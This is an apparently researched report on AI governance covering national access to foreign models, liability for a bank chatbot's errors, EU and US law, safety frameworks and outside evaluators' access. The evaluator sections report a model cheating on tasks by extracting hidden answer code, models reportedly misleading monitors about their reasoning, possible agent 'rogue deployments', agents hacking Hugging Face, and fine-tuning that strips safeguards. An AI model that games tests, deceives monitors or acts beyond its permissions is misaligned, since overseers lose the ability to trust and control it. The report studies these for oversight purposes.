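Some countries try to gain access to foreign models by offering incentives such as land and cheap electricity for data centres. In May 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt cluster of data centres in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI said the United Arab Emirates would be the first country to enable ChatGPT nationwide.

A data centre brings computing power closer, but it doesn't give the host country control of the model. The June directive applied to foreign nationals wherever the computers were, so a server in Abu Dhabi would not have kept Fable running for Emiratis. The host's protection is that it could respond by holding up permits or electricity for a building the company has spent billions on.

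Stanford's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo based partly on a June 2026 workshop with the Carnegie Endowment think tank, notes that critical minerals, a large market or valuable local data may also give countries leverage. But a country may be able to use its leverage only once, because companies will then look for other suppliers. Countries with nothing the United States wants have little to bargain with, and they often already have the least access. The memo also reports that many countries don't trust American assurances.

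The memo predicts that countries will combine assured access to foreign models with domestic capacity, such as their own model or a modified open model from abroad. This is better than relying on either alone. A country may need a frontier model for a few demanding jobs, such as finding flaws in the software that runs its power grid, while a cheaper model can answer questions about parking permits. A working fallback also strengthens the country's negotiating position by making a threat to cut off access less serious. But the plan is hard to carry out. According to Stanford, many national projects lack clear funding and technical expertise.

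Middle-sized countries could pool their purchasing power and build an alternative to American and Chinese technology. They would first have to agree on common standards, and Stanford warns that Washington might offer members separate deals to break up the group.

### Sharing resources, access or money

GovAI's report *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three things that rich countries and AI companies could share: resources for developing AI (chips, data, skilled people or knowledge of training methods), access to finished systems, or a portion of the money that AI earns. Supporters of sharing want economic growth in poorer countries, more national control over technology, or diplomatic influence, and what to share depends on which of these goals matters most.

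Sharing resources such as chips and know-how gives a country the most control, because it can build what it wants. This is also the hardest kind of sharing to reverse, and the country could build something dangerous. Giving access to a finished model is quicker and lets people benefit without training anything, but it can spread dangerous abilities, and the supplier can threaten to withdraw access. Giving money adds little to the risk of misuse and can pay for whatever people need most, but somebody has to agree to provide it, and it doesn't give people any influence over how companies build AI.

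A donor with $1 million for a country's schools could pay for about 111 million exchanges with Kimi K3.1 Pro or about 28 million with Fable 5.2, if each exchange sends 2,000 tokens and receives 500. If half the schools have no electricity, cash for solar panels would do more good than access to either model.

Dennis and colleagues also warn that sharing may be redundant if the market spreads AI quickly anyway, or may fail because the parties' interests conflict. Powerful states could use sharing to pressure weaker ones into policies they don't want. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with low-risk options, such as basic digital infrastructure and applications for development goals, while countries negotiate anything more ambitious. These first steps would reach people who get no benefit from open weights because they lack an internet connection or a device.

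### Free plans and credits

Companies already share access through free chatbots, which have probably reached more people than any intergovernmental scheme. They sometimes also offer paid plans free for a limited time. In November 2025, OpenAI began offering new users in India a free year of ChatGPT Go, which normally cost 399 rupees a month. Such offers temporarily remove the price barrier, and they also help companies win customers before charging them.

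Credits for organisations are larger but reach fewer people. StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program* describes credits for American state, local, tribal and territorial governments, with up to $100,000 for each smaller government. If every recipient got that maximum, the $15 million would reach 150 governments. The credits cover Anthropic's public models but not the restricted Mythos. The total is small next to OpenAI's $1 billion in credits for cyber defenders.

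### A ministry and a student

If a social security ministry wants a service that answers citizens' questions about benefits and that no foreign state can switch off, it should run an open-weight model on its own computers and keep a copy of everything the system needs. Free plans and credits don't meet this need, and an access agreement is only as reliable as the government behind it. The ministry probably doesn't need the largest model, since the answers to most questions are in its own rules.

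Even then, the ministry isn't fully independent. The United States also restricts exports of advanced chips, so the ministry should buy spare hardware early. Its staff have to repair flaws themselves or wait for a new version that a foreign developer may never publish. The ministry could still use a closed frontier model to check its software for weaknesses, as long as the benefits service keeps working without it.

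A student who needs a cheap tutor in a minority language can replace a chatbot that disappears. The harder problem is finding one that explains fractions correctly in that language. A free plan is the obvious first choice, though its allowance may run out sooner in a language that takes more tokens. A small model can run without an internet connection, but it needs a good enough laptop and is often weakest in languages with little text online.

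A school could pay for the tutor instead. Suppose the student has 20 exchanges on each of 200 school days, each exchange would take 2,000 tokens sent and 500 received in English, and the language takes three times as many tokens. Kimi K3.1 Pro would then cost $108 a year, compared with $36 in English, and Fable 5.2 would cost $432. For 10,000 students, Kimi would cost $1.08 million a year, enough to make it worth adapting a smaller open model to the language and running it for all the schools. Teachers and speakers of the language would have to supply text and check the answers, because a model can write fluently and still teach the wrong method.

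## Who is responsible for reducing a model's risks?

If a school's AI tutor teaches the wrong way to divide fractions, the cause could lie with the company that trained the model, the firm that adapted it or the school that didn't check it. One principle is that those who can foresee and prevent a harm should be responsible for it. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi gave an economic version of this principle, arguing that whoever could have avoided an accident most cheaply should bear its cost.

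If only those who know about a danger have to deal with it, companies benefit from not looking for dangers. Responsibility therefore has to cover dangers a company could have found with reasonable effort. A company that withholds information should also be responsible for any harm that others could have prevented with that information.

### A wrong answer from a bank's chatbot

Suppose a customer asks a bank's chatbot what it costs to repay €20,000 of a mortgage early. The chatbot answers that it costs nothing, which is true of the bank's current mortgages. But the customer has an older mortgage with a 2% charge for early repayment, and loses €400. The bank bought the chatbot from a software firm, which built it on a frontier model that the firm uses through an API.

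The developer knows how it trained the model and how often the model guesses in tests when it should answer "I don't know." It can train the model to guess less, which would help every bank and clinic that uses it. But the developer has never seen a given bank's mortgage contracts, and it won't learn that the model gave a wrong answer about them unless somebody reports it.

The software firm chose what the chatbot reads before it answers. It supplied the bank's current price list but not the old contracts. It could add those contracts, make the chatbot ask when the customer took out the mortgage, or send such questions to staff. The firm needs the bank to mention that older mortgages have different terms, or it won't know that any of this is necessary. It also needs the developer to describe the model's known weaknesses and to give notice before replacing the model, because a new version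 may fail tests that the old one passed.

The bank knows that a fifth of its mortgages are on the old terms, and it decides which questions the chatbot may answer. It can also test the chatbot on real contracts and refund the €400. It can't inspect the model, so it depends on the other two companies for error rates and for records of what the chatbot had read before it answered.

A hypothetical example shows why the bank's knowledge matters. If the chatbot has 50,000 conversations a month, 1,500 of them about early repayment, and a fifth of those customers have old mortgages, it misleads 300 people a month, in 0.6% of its conversations. A bank employee who tested the chatbot on ten old contracts would find the problem in an afternoon. A developer's general benchmark would not reveal it, and a random sample of 100 conversations would miss it 55% of the time (0.994^100).

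The customer could check the contract, but people ask a chatbot because they don't know the answer, and this one's answer sounded certain. The customer needs to know that a machine is answering and how to reach a person. Small print saying that answers may be wrong leaves the consequences of a mistake with the person least able to avoid it.

A Canadian tribunal took a similar view in 2024. Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that passengers could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on its website. The tribunal rejected both arguments and ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so the case didn't settle how an airline and its suppliers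 should share such a loss.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act distinguishes a model from a system built on it. The developer is the model's provider. The bank's chatbot is a system, and its provider is whichever company offers it under its own name, which could be the software firm or the bank. The table lists the main duties.

| Who | Main duties | Apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of a general-purpose model | Document the model, tell firms that build on it what it can and can't do, follow a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data | 2 August 2025 |
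| Developer of a model with systemic risk | All of the above, and also test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | 2 August 2025 |
| Provider of a chatbot | Make sure people know they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | Follow the instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, monitor it, keep its logs for at least six months | 2 December 2027 |

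Systemic risk means large-scale risk from the most capable models. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 calculations. The European Commission can fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet these duties. Its chapter on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk. A developer that signs the chapter writes a framework for managing such risks, applies it before each release and reports the results to the EU's AI Office. The developer must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model. Meta refused to sign the Code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. The Code is voluntary, as LawAI's *The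 EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* points out, but the Commission has indicated that it will focus on whether signatories keep to it and that they can expect "increased trust".

Bad mortgage advice is not a systemic risk, so the most demanding duties don't help the bank's customer. The simpler duty to tell the software firm about the model's limitations helps the customer most.

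The bank's own duties depend on how it uses the chatbot. Under the Act, assessing whether someone can have a loan is a high-risk use, but answering questions about charges is not. *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Jordan Mills, 2026) says that deployers take on a provider's duties if they put their own brand on a high-risk system, substantially modify it, or turn another system to a high-risk use. A bank that started using its chatbot to assess loan applicants would therefore take on those duties. Some deployers, including banks that assess credit, must also assess the effects on people's fundamental rights.

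A separate test determines when a firm that retrains a model becomes the provider of a new one. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set the threshold at a third of the computing used to train the original, or about 3.3 × 10^24 calculations for a model trained with 10^25. Almost no bank or supplier will reach it. If the software firm retrained a model with 100 billion weights on 100 million tokens of bank conversations, it would need roughly 6 × 10^19 calculations (six per weight per token), less than a 50,000th of the threshold.

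This spares small firms a lot of paperwork, but computing power is a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model's safety. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed most of the safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. They also found that training on harmless examples could weaken safeguards. The software firm could weaken the model's safeguards this way without noticing, and the developer's safety test results would no longer apply to the model the bank was using.

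### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026. A week beforehand, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force and delayed them. Stand-alone systems, which include AI used in hiring, education and credit assessment (National Law Review), now have until 2 December 2027, and systems built into products such as medical devices have until August 2028. The duties on general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025 according to the law firm CMS (2026), stayed in place. So did the duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI (Cobalt, *digital omnibus on ai*). The Omnibus also gives the AI Office a larger role in enforcement (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

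Until the end of 2027, the Act requires much more of developers than of deployers. A bank that uses AI to score loan applicants has 16 more months before the Act requires it to assign trained people to oversee the system. Data protection and consumer credit law already apply to the bank.

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) argues that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are excessive and that the Omnibus should have changed them. Raposo calls the changes it did make "more cosmetic than real" and says that the EU only gained time. People who want stronger duties for deployers complain that the Act requires too little. The delay leaves both sides waiting, since companies still have to prepare for the same rules and loan applicants don't yet have the protection.

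### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 calculations, and puts no duties on a bank that only uses a model. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. These developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, and they may not punish employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks.

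According to *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment (Ziosi, 2026), companies hold much of the expertise, so under the law the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and publish the evidence, and gives public bodies powers to check that evidence. A year after the law passed, California still had to work out important details, such as how much a framework must include and how officials should sort through incident reports.

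New York and Illinois have since passed their own frontier AI laws, which also cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). There is no comparable federal law. On 29 September 2026, the leading developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House, under which they police themselves.

### How contracts pass duties along

Contracts divide responsibility for reducing risks where the law doesn't assign it. A developer's standard terms typically make the business customer responsible for checking the model's answers, and they often cap the developer's liability at what the customer paid over the previous year. The software firm must also follow the developer's usage policy and pass it on to the bank. Anthropic's 2025 usage policy, for instance, required a qualified professional to review advice in fields such as finance before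 it reached the individuals it affected. A bank can't review advice this way for a chatbot that answers 50,000 customers a month, so to comply it would have to limit the chatbot to simpler questions.

The cap can leave the developer liable for very little. If the bank's chatbot causes 300 customers a month to lose €400 each, their losses total €1.44 million a year. If the software firm paid the developer €20,000 in that year, the developer owes the firm at most €20,000, even if a fault in the model caused every mistake. A large bank may be able to negotiate better terms. The small clinic considering a chatbot for its patients would have to accept the standard terms, although it is much less able to find a model's faults.

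Legislators can limit how far contracts shift responsibility. A developer can't use a contract to escape its duty under the AI Act to inform the firms that build on its model. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product and stop manufacturers from contracting out of liability to injured people. They cover injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses. A patient hurt by a medical chatbot might therefore have a claim against its manufacturer, while the mortgage customer would have to rely on the bank.

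### What developers promise in their safety frameworks

SB 53 and the Code of Practice both rely on frameworks that developers write for themselves. In December 2025, researchers at the French non-profit SaferAI published grades for the 12 frameworks that companies had released after the Seoul summit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scores each framework on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores range from 0%, if the framework doesn't mention the criterion, to 100%. The paper weights the criteria by importance and gives equal weight to four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governance.

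Anthropic had the highest score, averaging 34% across the four areas (26%, 21%, 41% and 49%). OpenAI scored 33%, Google DeepMind 20% and Cohere, a Canadian developer, 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could have improved a great deal without developing new practices.

Risk analysis was the weakest area. Even the best practices combined would have scored only 39%, and no company reached 25% for defining how much risk it was willing to accept. Companies tended to promise to prevent "severe" harm without saying how they would measure it. None scored above 10% for looking for kinds of risk they hadn't already listed. In governance, only Anthropic described in detail a role similar to an executive in charge of risk, and seven companies scored zero for internal audit.

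The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, since nuclear engineers have had decades to develop their methods. The scores are also an unreliable way to rank the companies' safety. They measure written commitments, which may differ from what a company does. xAI, for example, had committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that normally contains them. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind, but two other ratings that cover more than frameworks put Google DeepMind ahead. SaferAI had also helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which came third. Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026.

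AI companies' safety frameworks bind them only loosely. Many say that a company "may consider" a step such as pausing development, and it is often unclear who makes the final decision. This weakens SB 53, the California law that allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear. The law can penalise a company more easily for breaking a precise promise than a vague one, such as a promise to consider a pause. California could reduce the problem by requiring more detail in the frameworks.

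### Problems that nobody has solved

Some gaps in the frameworks exist because nobody knows how to fill them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reviews the literature on each stage of risk management, from planning to mitigation. It examines whether each unsolved problem comes from a lack of scientific agreement, a conflict between AI practice and established risk management, or organisations failing to do what everyone agrees they should. It also identifies who is best placed to work on each problem: developers, deployers, regulators, standards bodies, researchers or outside evaluators.

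The cause of a problem affects who can fix it. A regulator can fine a company that skips an agreed test, but it takes research to develop a reliable way to estimate the chance that a model helps someone build a weapon. Until researchers succeed, a rule requiring a precise estimate would mostly produce invented numbers.

Risk management normally starts by stating what a system is for and how people might misuse it. A bank can briefly state what its system is for, but the developer of a general-purpose model can't. Ziosi and colleagues found that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature and that most organisations don't list misuse scenarios systematically. A bank could start listing misuse scenarios for its own system now.

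The paper proposes no solutions, and it leaves out monitoring, reporting and communication to keep its scope manageable. The bank's chatbot went wrong in those areas. The bank knew about the old mortgages but the software firm didn't, and the firm still wouldn't have known about them if every technical problem had been solved in the developer's laboratory.

### Who should carry most of the burden?

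Weidinger and colleagues argued in 2021 that developers should bear most of the responsibility for reducing a model's risks, because few others could examine the models. More people can test them now, but a developer can still fix a fault once for everyone, while thousands of deployers would each have to work around it. When a company uses a model only internally, no outside deployer shares the work.

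People who would put more of the burden on deployers point out that harm often depends on local facts, such as the terms of an old mortgage. Making developers pay for every such harm could also reduce access. A developer liable for medical advice given in a clinic it had never heard of might ban medical uses or sell only to large hospitals it could inspect.

The two positions suit different harms, so they conflict less than they seem to. The developer is better placed to fix a tendency to guess, which affects every customer's product, and to stop a model from helping with weapons, since the user may be the attacker. The deployer is better placed to check facts about its own customers. Responsibility is harder to assign when a model's weakness becomes harmful only in a particular setting. In those cases both should have duties, and the developer can often help most by sharing information with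 the deployer.

People also disagree about whether developers can be left to do their share voluntarily. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, thinks they can. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) reports that he considers safety the developers' job and thinks fears of AI are "becoming a panic". Anthropic's Dario Amodei disagrees, writing in an essay on 30 November 2026 that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because a single company that defects can put the public at risk.

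Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a federal law based on five principles. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, summarises them:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and the government could block a release, or even training and internal use, through a defined legal process.
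- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee.
- A much more capable model could not help to build its successors until a waiting period had passed.
- The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) puts the proposed waiting period at 60 to 90 days. Anthropic already waits 14 days, and it has postponed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. A company that waits much longer than its rivals risks falling behind, so the gap between 14 days and 60 supports Amodei's argument for a law.

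Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would get rules they can afford and start-ups can't. The worry about fixed costs is reasonable. If compliance cost $10 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it, and one with $50 million would spend 20%. But Sacks applied the argument to the many small custom models that businesses use, whereas Amodei's principles concern frontier models. The plan would affect the bank's supplier only if Congress defined "frontier" badly. A revenue threshold like California's would also protect most start-ups, though it would exempt a small company with a dangerous model from the main duties. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about small models too, especially open-weight ones.

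Companies could also capture regulation by shaping its details. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes a confidential Anthropic draft, obtained by Politico, which would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Those figures closely match SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk, so Anthropic didn't invent a lenient standard for itself. Still, officials couldn't block a model that was likely to cause 40 deaths. Noah's *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (2026) supports regulation but warns against letting Anthropic and OpenAI design it. This approach seems a better response to the risk of capture than having no law.

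Ordinary liability law would still cover harms below such thresholds. Anthropic (2026) accepted in its June proposals that obeying a federal AI law shouldn't by itself protect a developer from claims under state law. Keeping those claims available matters more to people like the mortgage customer than any of the five principles. Democrats take control of Congress in January and have promised comprehensive AI legislation, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek that the Trump administration would veto it.

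## What access do outside evaluators need and get?

A company that trains a frontier model usually chooses the tests, decides how to count the results and selects what to publish, and it profits if the model is judged safe enough to release. Even a company acting in good faith can make a weak argument. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on automated AI research and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about use of its model, but METR thought the survey revealed little about the overall risk because of problems with its sample size, questions and framing.

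METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers a later report, from August. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR could judge this because Anthropic had shown it a private version of the report and a lot of other unpublished data.

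An outside evaluator is a person or organization, independent of the developer, that tests a model for dangerous abilities or failures. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of the software tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, measured by how long they take a person. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of these figures robust. Someone who saw only one of them couldn't have known how much it depended on how METR treated cheating.

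### What each level of access can reveal

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model could help a criminal break into a hospital's network. For each level of access, the table gives one question that the access can help answer and one that it can't.

| What the evaluator can examine | Can help to answer | Can't answer |
|---|---|---|
| The public model | Will the product help a criminal who simply asks? | How much would it help if its safeguards failed? |
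| A version without safeguards | How much would it help if its safeguards failed? | If an attack fails, does the model lack the skill or is it holding back? |
| Raw reasoning and training information | Did the model recognise the test, or had it seen the answers in training? | Is the written reasoning a true account of how the model reached its answer? |
| The model's internals | Does the model have a hacking ability that no prompt has brought out? | Would the hospital's staff notice the intruder in time? |

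If the public model refuses a request, the evaluator can't tell whether the model lacks the skill or a filter stopped it. Any dangerous capability the evaluator finds is already available to criminals. A developer can avoid both problems by giving evaluators access before release, with the filters switched off, to a "helpful-only" version of the model, which it hasn't trained to refuse.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but developers often don't show customers the raw text. This text can reveal cheating or a model's awareness that it is being tested, but it can also mislead, since some unreleased models reportedly give monitors a false account of their reasoning. Evaluators also benefit from information about training. A developer might tell them only which topics it left out of the training data, or let them search the data.

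*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access. With "black-box" access, an evaluator can only send requests and read the output. With "white-box" access, the evaluator can fully examine and alter the model's internals, which include its weights and its activations (the numbers it computes as it processes a text). "Grey-box" access is in between, and may include the probability that the model assigns to each possible next token. The paper cites studies in which tests of the internals uncovered dangerous abilities that questioning had missed.

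Those probabilities help evaluators assess rare failures. If a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries, an evaluator who asks 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it (0.9999^1000). If a million users each ask once, about 100 will get it. The probabilities let the evaluator calculate how likely that answer is without waiting for it to appear.

Outside evaluators also have questions about the company that develops a model. METR wrote that ordinary testing before release can't establish whether newer models are just getting better at evading the developer's monitoring. Material such as logs, source code, training details and internal documents could help, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls access to it "outside-the-box" access.

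### Government institutes and METR

The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, test models under voluntary agreements with developers. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that it had given both institutes versions of its models with and without safeguards, along with unpublished details of how the safeguards worked. But according to Charnock and colleagues, the UK institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before the model's release that month. US officials can now have access to a model for up to 30 days under the government's voluntary framework, but the public may not learn what they find.

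METR also works under agreements with developers. It is funded by donations, but the companies it assesses give it model access and free tokens. For its September 2026 test of Claude Opus 5.5, METR had API access for 10 business days (METR, 2026). That was longer than the British institute had with Sonnet 4.5, but half of the 20 business days that the EU's Code of Practice describes as appropriate for most evaluations. OpenAI gave METR deeper access to GPT-5.6 Sol, including the raw reasoning and a "railfree" version of the model.

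In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't make them very hard to stop. Tests of public products alone could not have supported this conclusion.

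METR's longest stay was at Anthropic, where it examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff there for more than eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. METR (2026) had earlier assessed Claude Mythos 5.2 using an API and some information from Anthropic. That report refers readers to the longer study for a broader picture.

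METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, arguing that it could help other developers advance faster. The public therefore can't check that evidence. METR had secured the right to disclose the redactions, so readers at least know how much they are relying on its judgement.

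Other agreements gave companies more control. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summaries for the Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 system cards, the documents developers publish about a model's testing. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol needed OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on unpublished information. METR says it changed no conclusions, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

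The four companies in the *Frontier Risk Report* couldn't veto the report, but any of them could have left the project without METR telling the public. METR admits that its need for good relations with companies affected its decisions, including how often it disputed redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. Its openness about this makes the reports more credible, but an evaluator who annoys a company may still be denied access next time.

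### Academics and independent researchers

Most academics use the same products and APIs as other customers. They can examine the internals of open-weight models, but not those of the stronger closed models. Even ordinary testing can go wrong because, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*, developers sometimes update a model during a study, or switch to a weaker version when their servers are overloaded, without telling the researchers.

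Independent researchers can also lose their accounts. Some safety research requires trying to get past a model's safeguards, which terms of service often forbid. Midjourney, an image-generation company, suspended the film artist Reid Southen after Southen showed that its model could reproduce scenes from well-known films. Vetted customers, such as bug hunters approved to use Mythos, can lose their access too.

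In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed two kinds of protection for researchers. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue those who act in good faith and disclose flaws responsibly. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts, for example by letting universities vet researchers or by giving suspended researchers an independent appeal. Protection would depend on what people did with their access, so a company could still act against anyone who harmed users, including criminals posing as researchers.

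Developers that sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice similarly promise not to retaliate against independent evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results, as long as the evaluators don't deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data or endanger the public. Developers can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. But the promise is part of the rules on evaluators whom developers select for access, so it may not protect a researcher with an ordinary account.

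### What the EU can demand

The arrangements above mostly depend on the developer's consent, but the EU's AI Office can compel access. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the European Commission, of which the office is part, demand documents and other information from the developer of a general-purpose model. If that isn't enough to judge whether the developer is complying with the Act, Article 92 lets the office evaluate the model. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists.

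For such an evaluation, the Commission can require access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code, and it can appoint outside experts to carry it out. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine developers that refuse. Academics can't use these powers to get access for their own studies. It is unclear how far the powers extend to models that only a company's own staff use, because the Act's duties apply to models on the EU market.

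The Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without specifying what this means. The word may refer to "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" processes. Charnock and colleagues suggest a level of access for each:

- **Best practice:** black-box access and minimal information, which might suit a minor update or a low-risk model.
- **State of the art:** grey-box access and substantial information, for a model with much greater abilities than its predecessor.
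- **More innovative:** white-box access and comprehensive information, for example when the decision to release depends on the results.

The Commission doesn't have to adopt this interpretation, under which a developer could offer the shallowest access and still claim to follow best practice. The levels would be more useful if the Commission also specified which level each model needs.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

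Evaluators who work inside a company need its employees to speak freely. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, three researchers working for METR spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises, according to METR's account in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR published its findings in late August. On 9 October OpenAI said it had fired three of its safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

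Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reported both sides' accounts for the Associated Press. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three researchers violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that he was dismissed because of how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material. The researchers feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement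 about safety, and urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside monitors into the company.

OpenAI didn't say what information was involved, so outsiders can't tell whether the company had a good reason to protect it. Whichever account is right, other employees now have a reason to tell evaluators less. OpenAI could reduce this effect by writing down what staff may share with evaluators and who decides when it's unclear.

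### Theft, confidentiality and cost

Developers reasonably worry that outsiders with deep access could leak a model or let someone steal it. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its API keys in March and used about $600,000 of credits over three weeks. In May, hackers who may have wanted access to frontier models probed its systems. METR had accidentally exposed some sensitive model output to the internet, but it found no evidence that the attackers reached it. Internal barriers limited the damage from the stolen key, which worked only for public models and had been exposed by a researcher without sensitive access. METR has since hired a security lead and separated its public systems from its internal ones.

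Evaluators can have deep access without a copy of the model. Charnock and colleagues point out that they can run many tests of the internals through an API while the weights stay on the developer's computers, or they can work at the developer's offices. Some risk remains because a skilled evaluator could use the next-token probabilities to work out details such as the model's size.

An evaluator that works with several companies might also pass trade secrets between them by accident. METR (2026) restricts its most sensitive information to the researchers directly involved, who refer to unreleased models by code names. Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that sees them could train its next model on them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a trial of "double blind" evaluation, which aims to hide the questions from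 the developer and the weights from the evaluator. The trial used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the cheapest model in its family, so it doesn't show that the method is practical for the largest models.

Outside evaluations also take up employees' time and can delay a release. During a long evaluation, the model may change so much that the results no longer apply to the version the company releases. Standard agreements and a single contact person would save some of this time. The cost of a few employees is a weak reason for companies that spend billions on computing to refuse access. Amodei's proposed law would have outside evaluators work inside these companies with roughly the same access as employees.

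Even with enough access, expert evaluators wouldn't replace the people a model affects. They could measure how often a medical chatbot gives unsafe advice in the language a clinic's patients speak, but they couldn't decide for those patients what rate is acceptable.

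## How can affected people take part in a risk assessment?

The clinic that is considering a chatbot could involve its patients at every stage of a risk assessment. Patients could name harms that staff had missed, test the chatbot in their own language, say how much unsafe advice they would tolerate, choose between mitigations, and report problems once the service was running. No single method suits all these tasks. A questionnaire can show how many patients would accept a given error rate, but it is a poor way to discover a harm that nobody at the clinic has thought of, because whoever writes the questions has to think of the harm first.

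### Arnstein's ladder

The clinic also has to decide how much power to give its patients. *Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) ranks forms of participation solely by how much power they give participants, using examples from American programmes for poor city neighbourhoods. The table lists the ladder's eight rungs from most power to least, with an invented example from the clinic for each.

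| Rung | Arnstein's category | What it might look like at the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| 8. Citizen control | Citizen power | Patients run the clinic and decide whether it has a chatbot |
| 7. Delegated power | Citizen power | Patients hold most of the seats on the committee that decides |
| 6. Partnership | Citizen power | Patients and managers negotiate the terms together |
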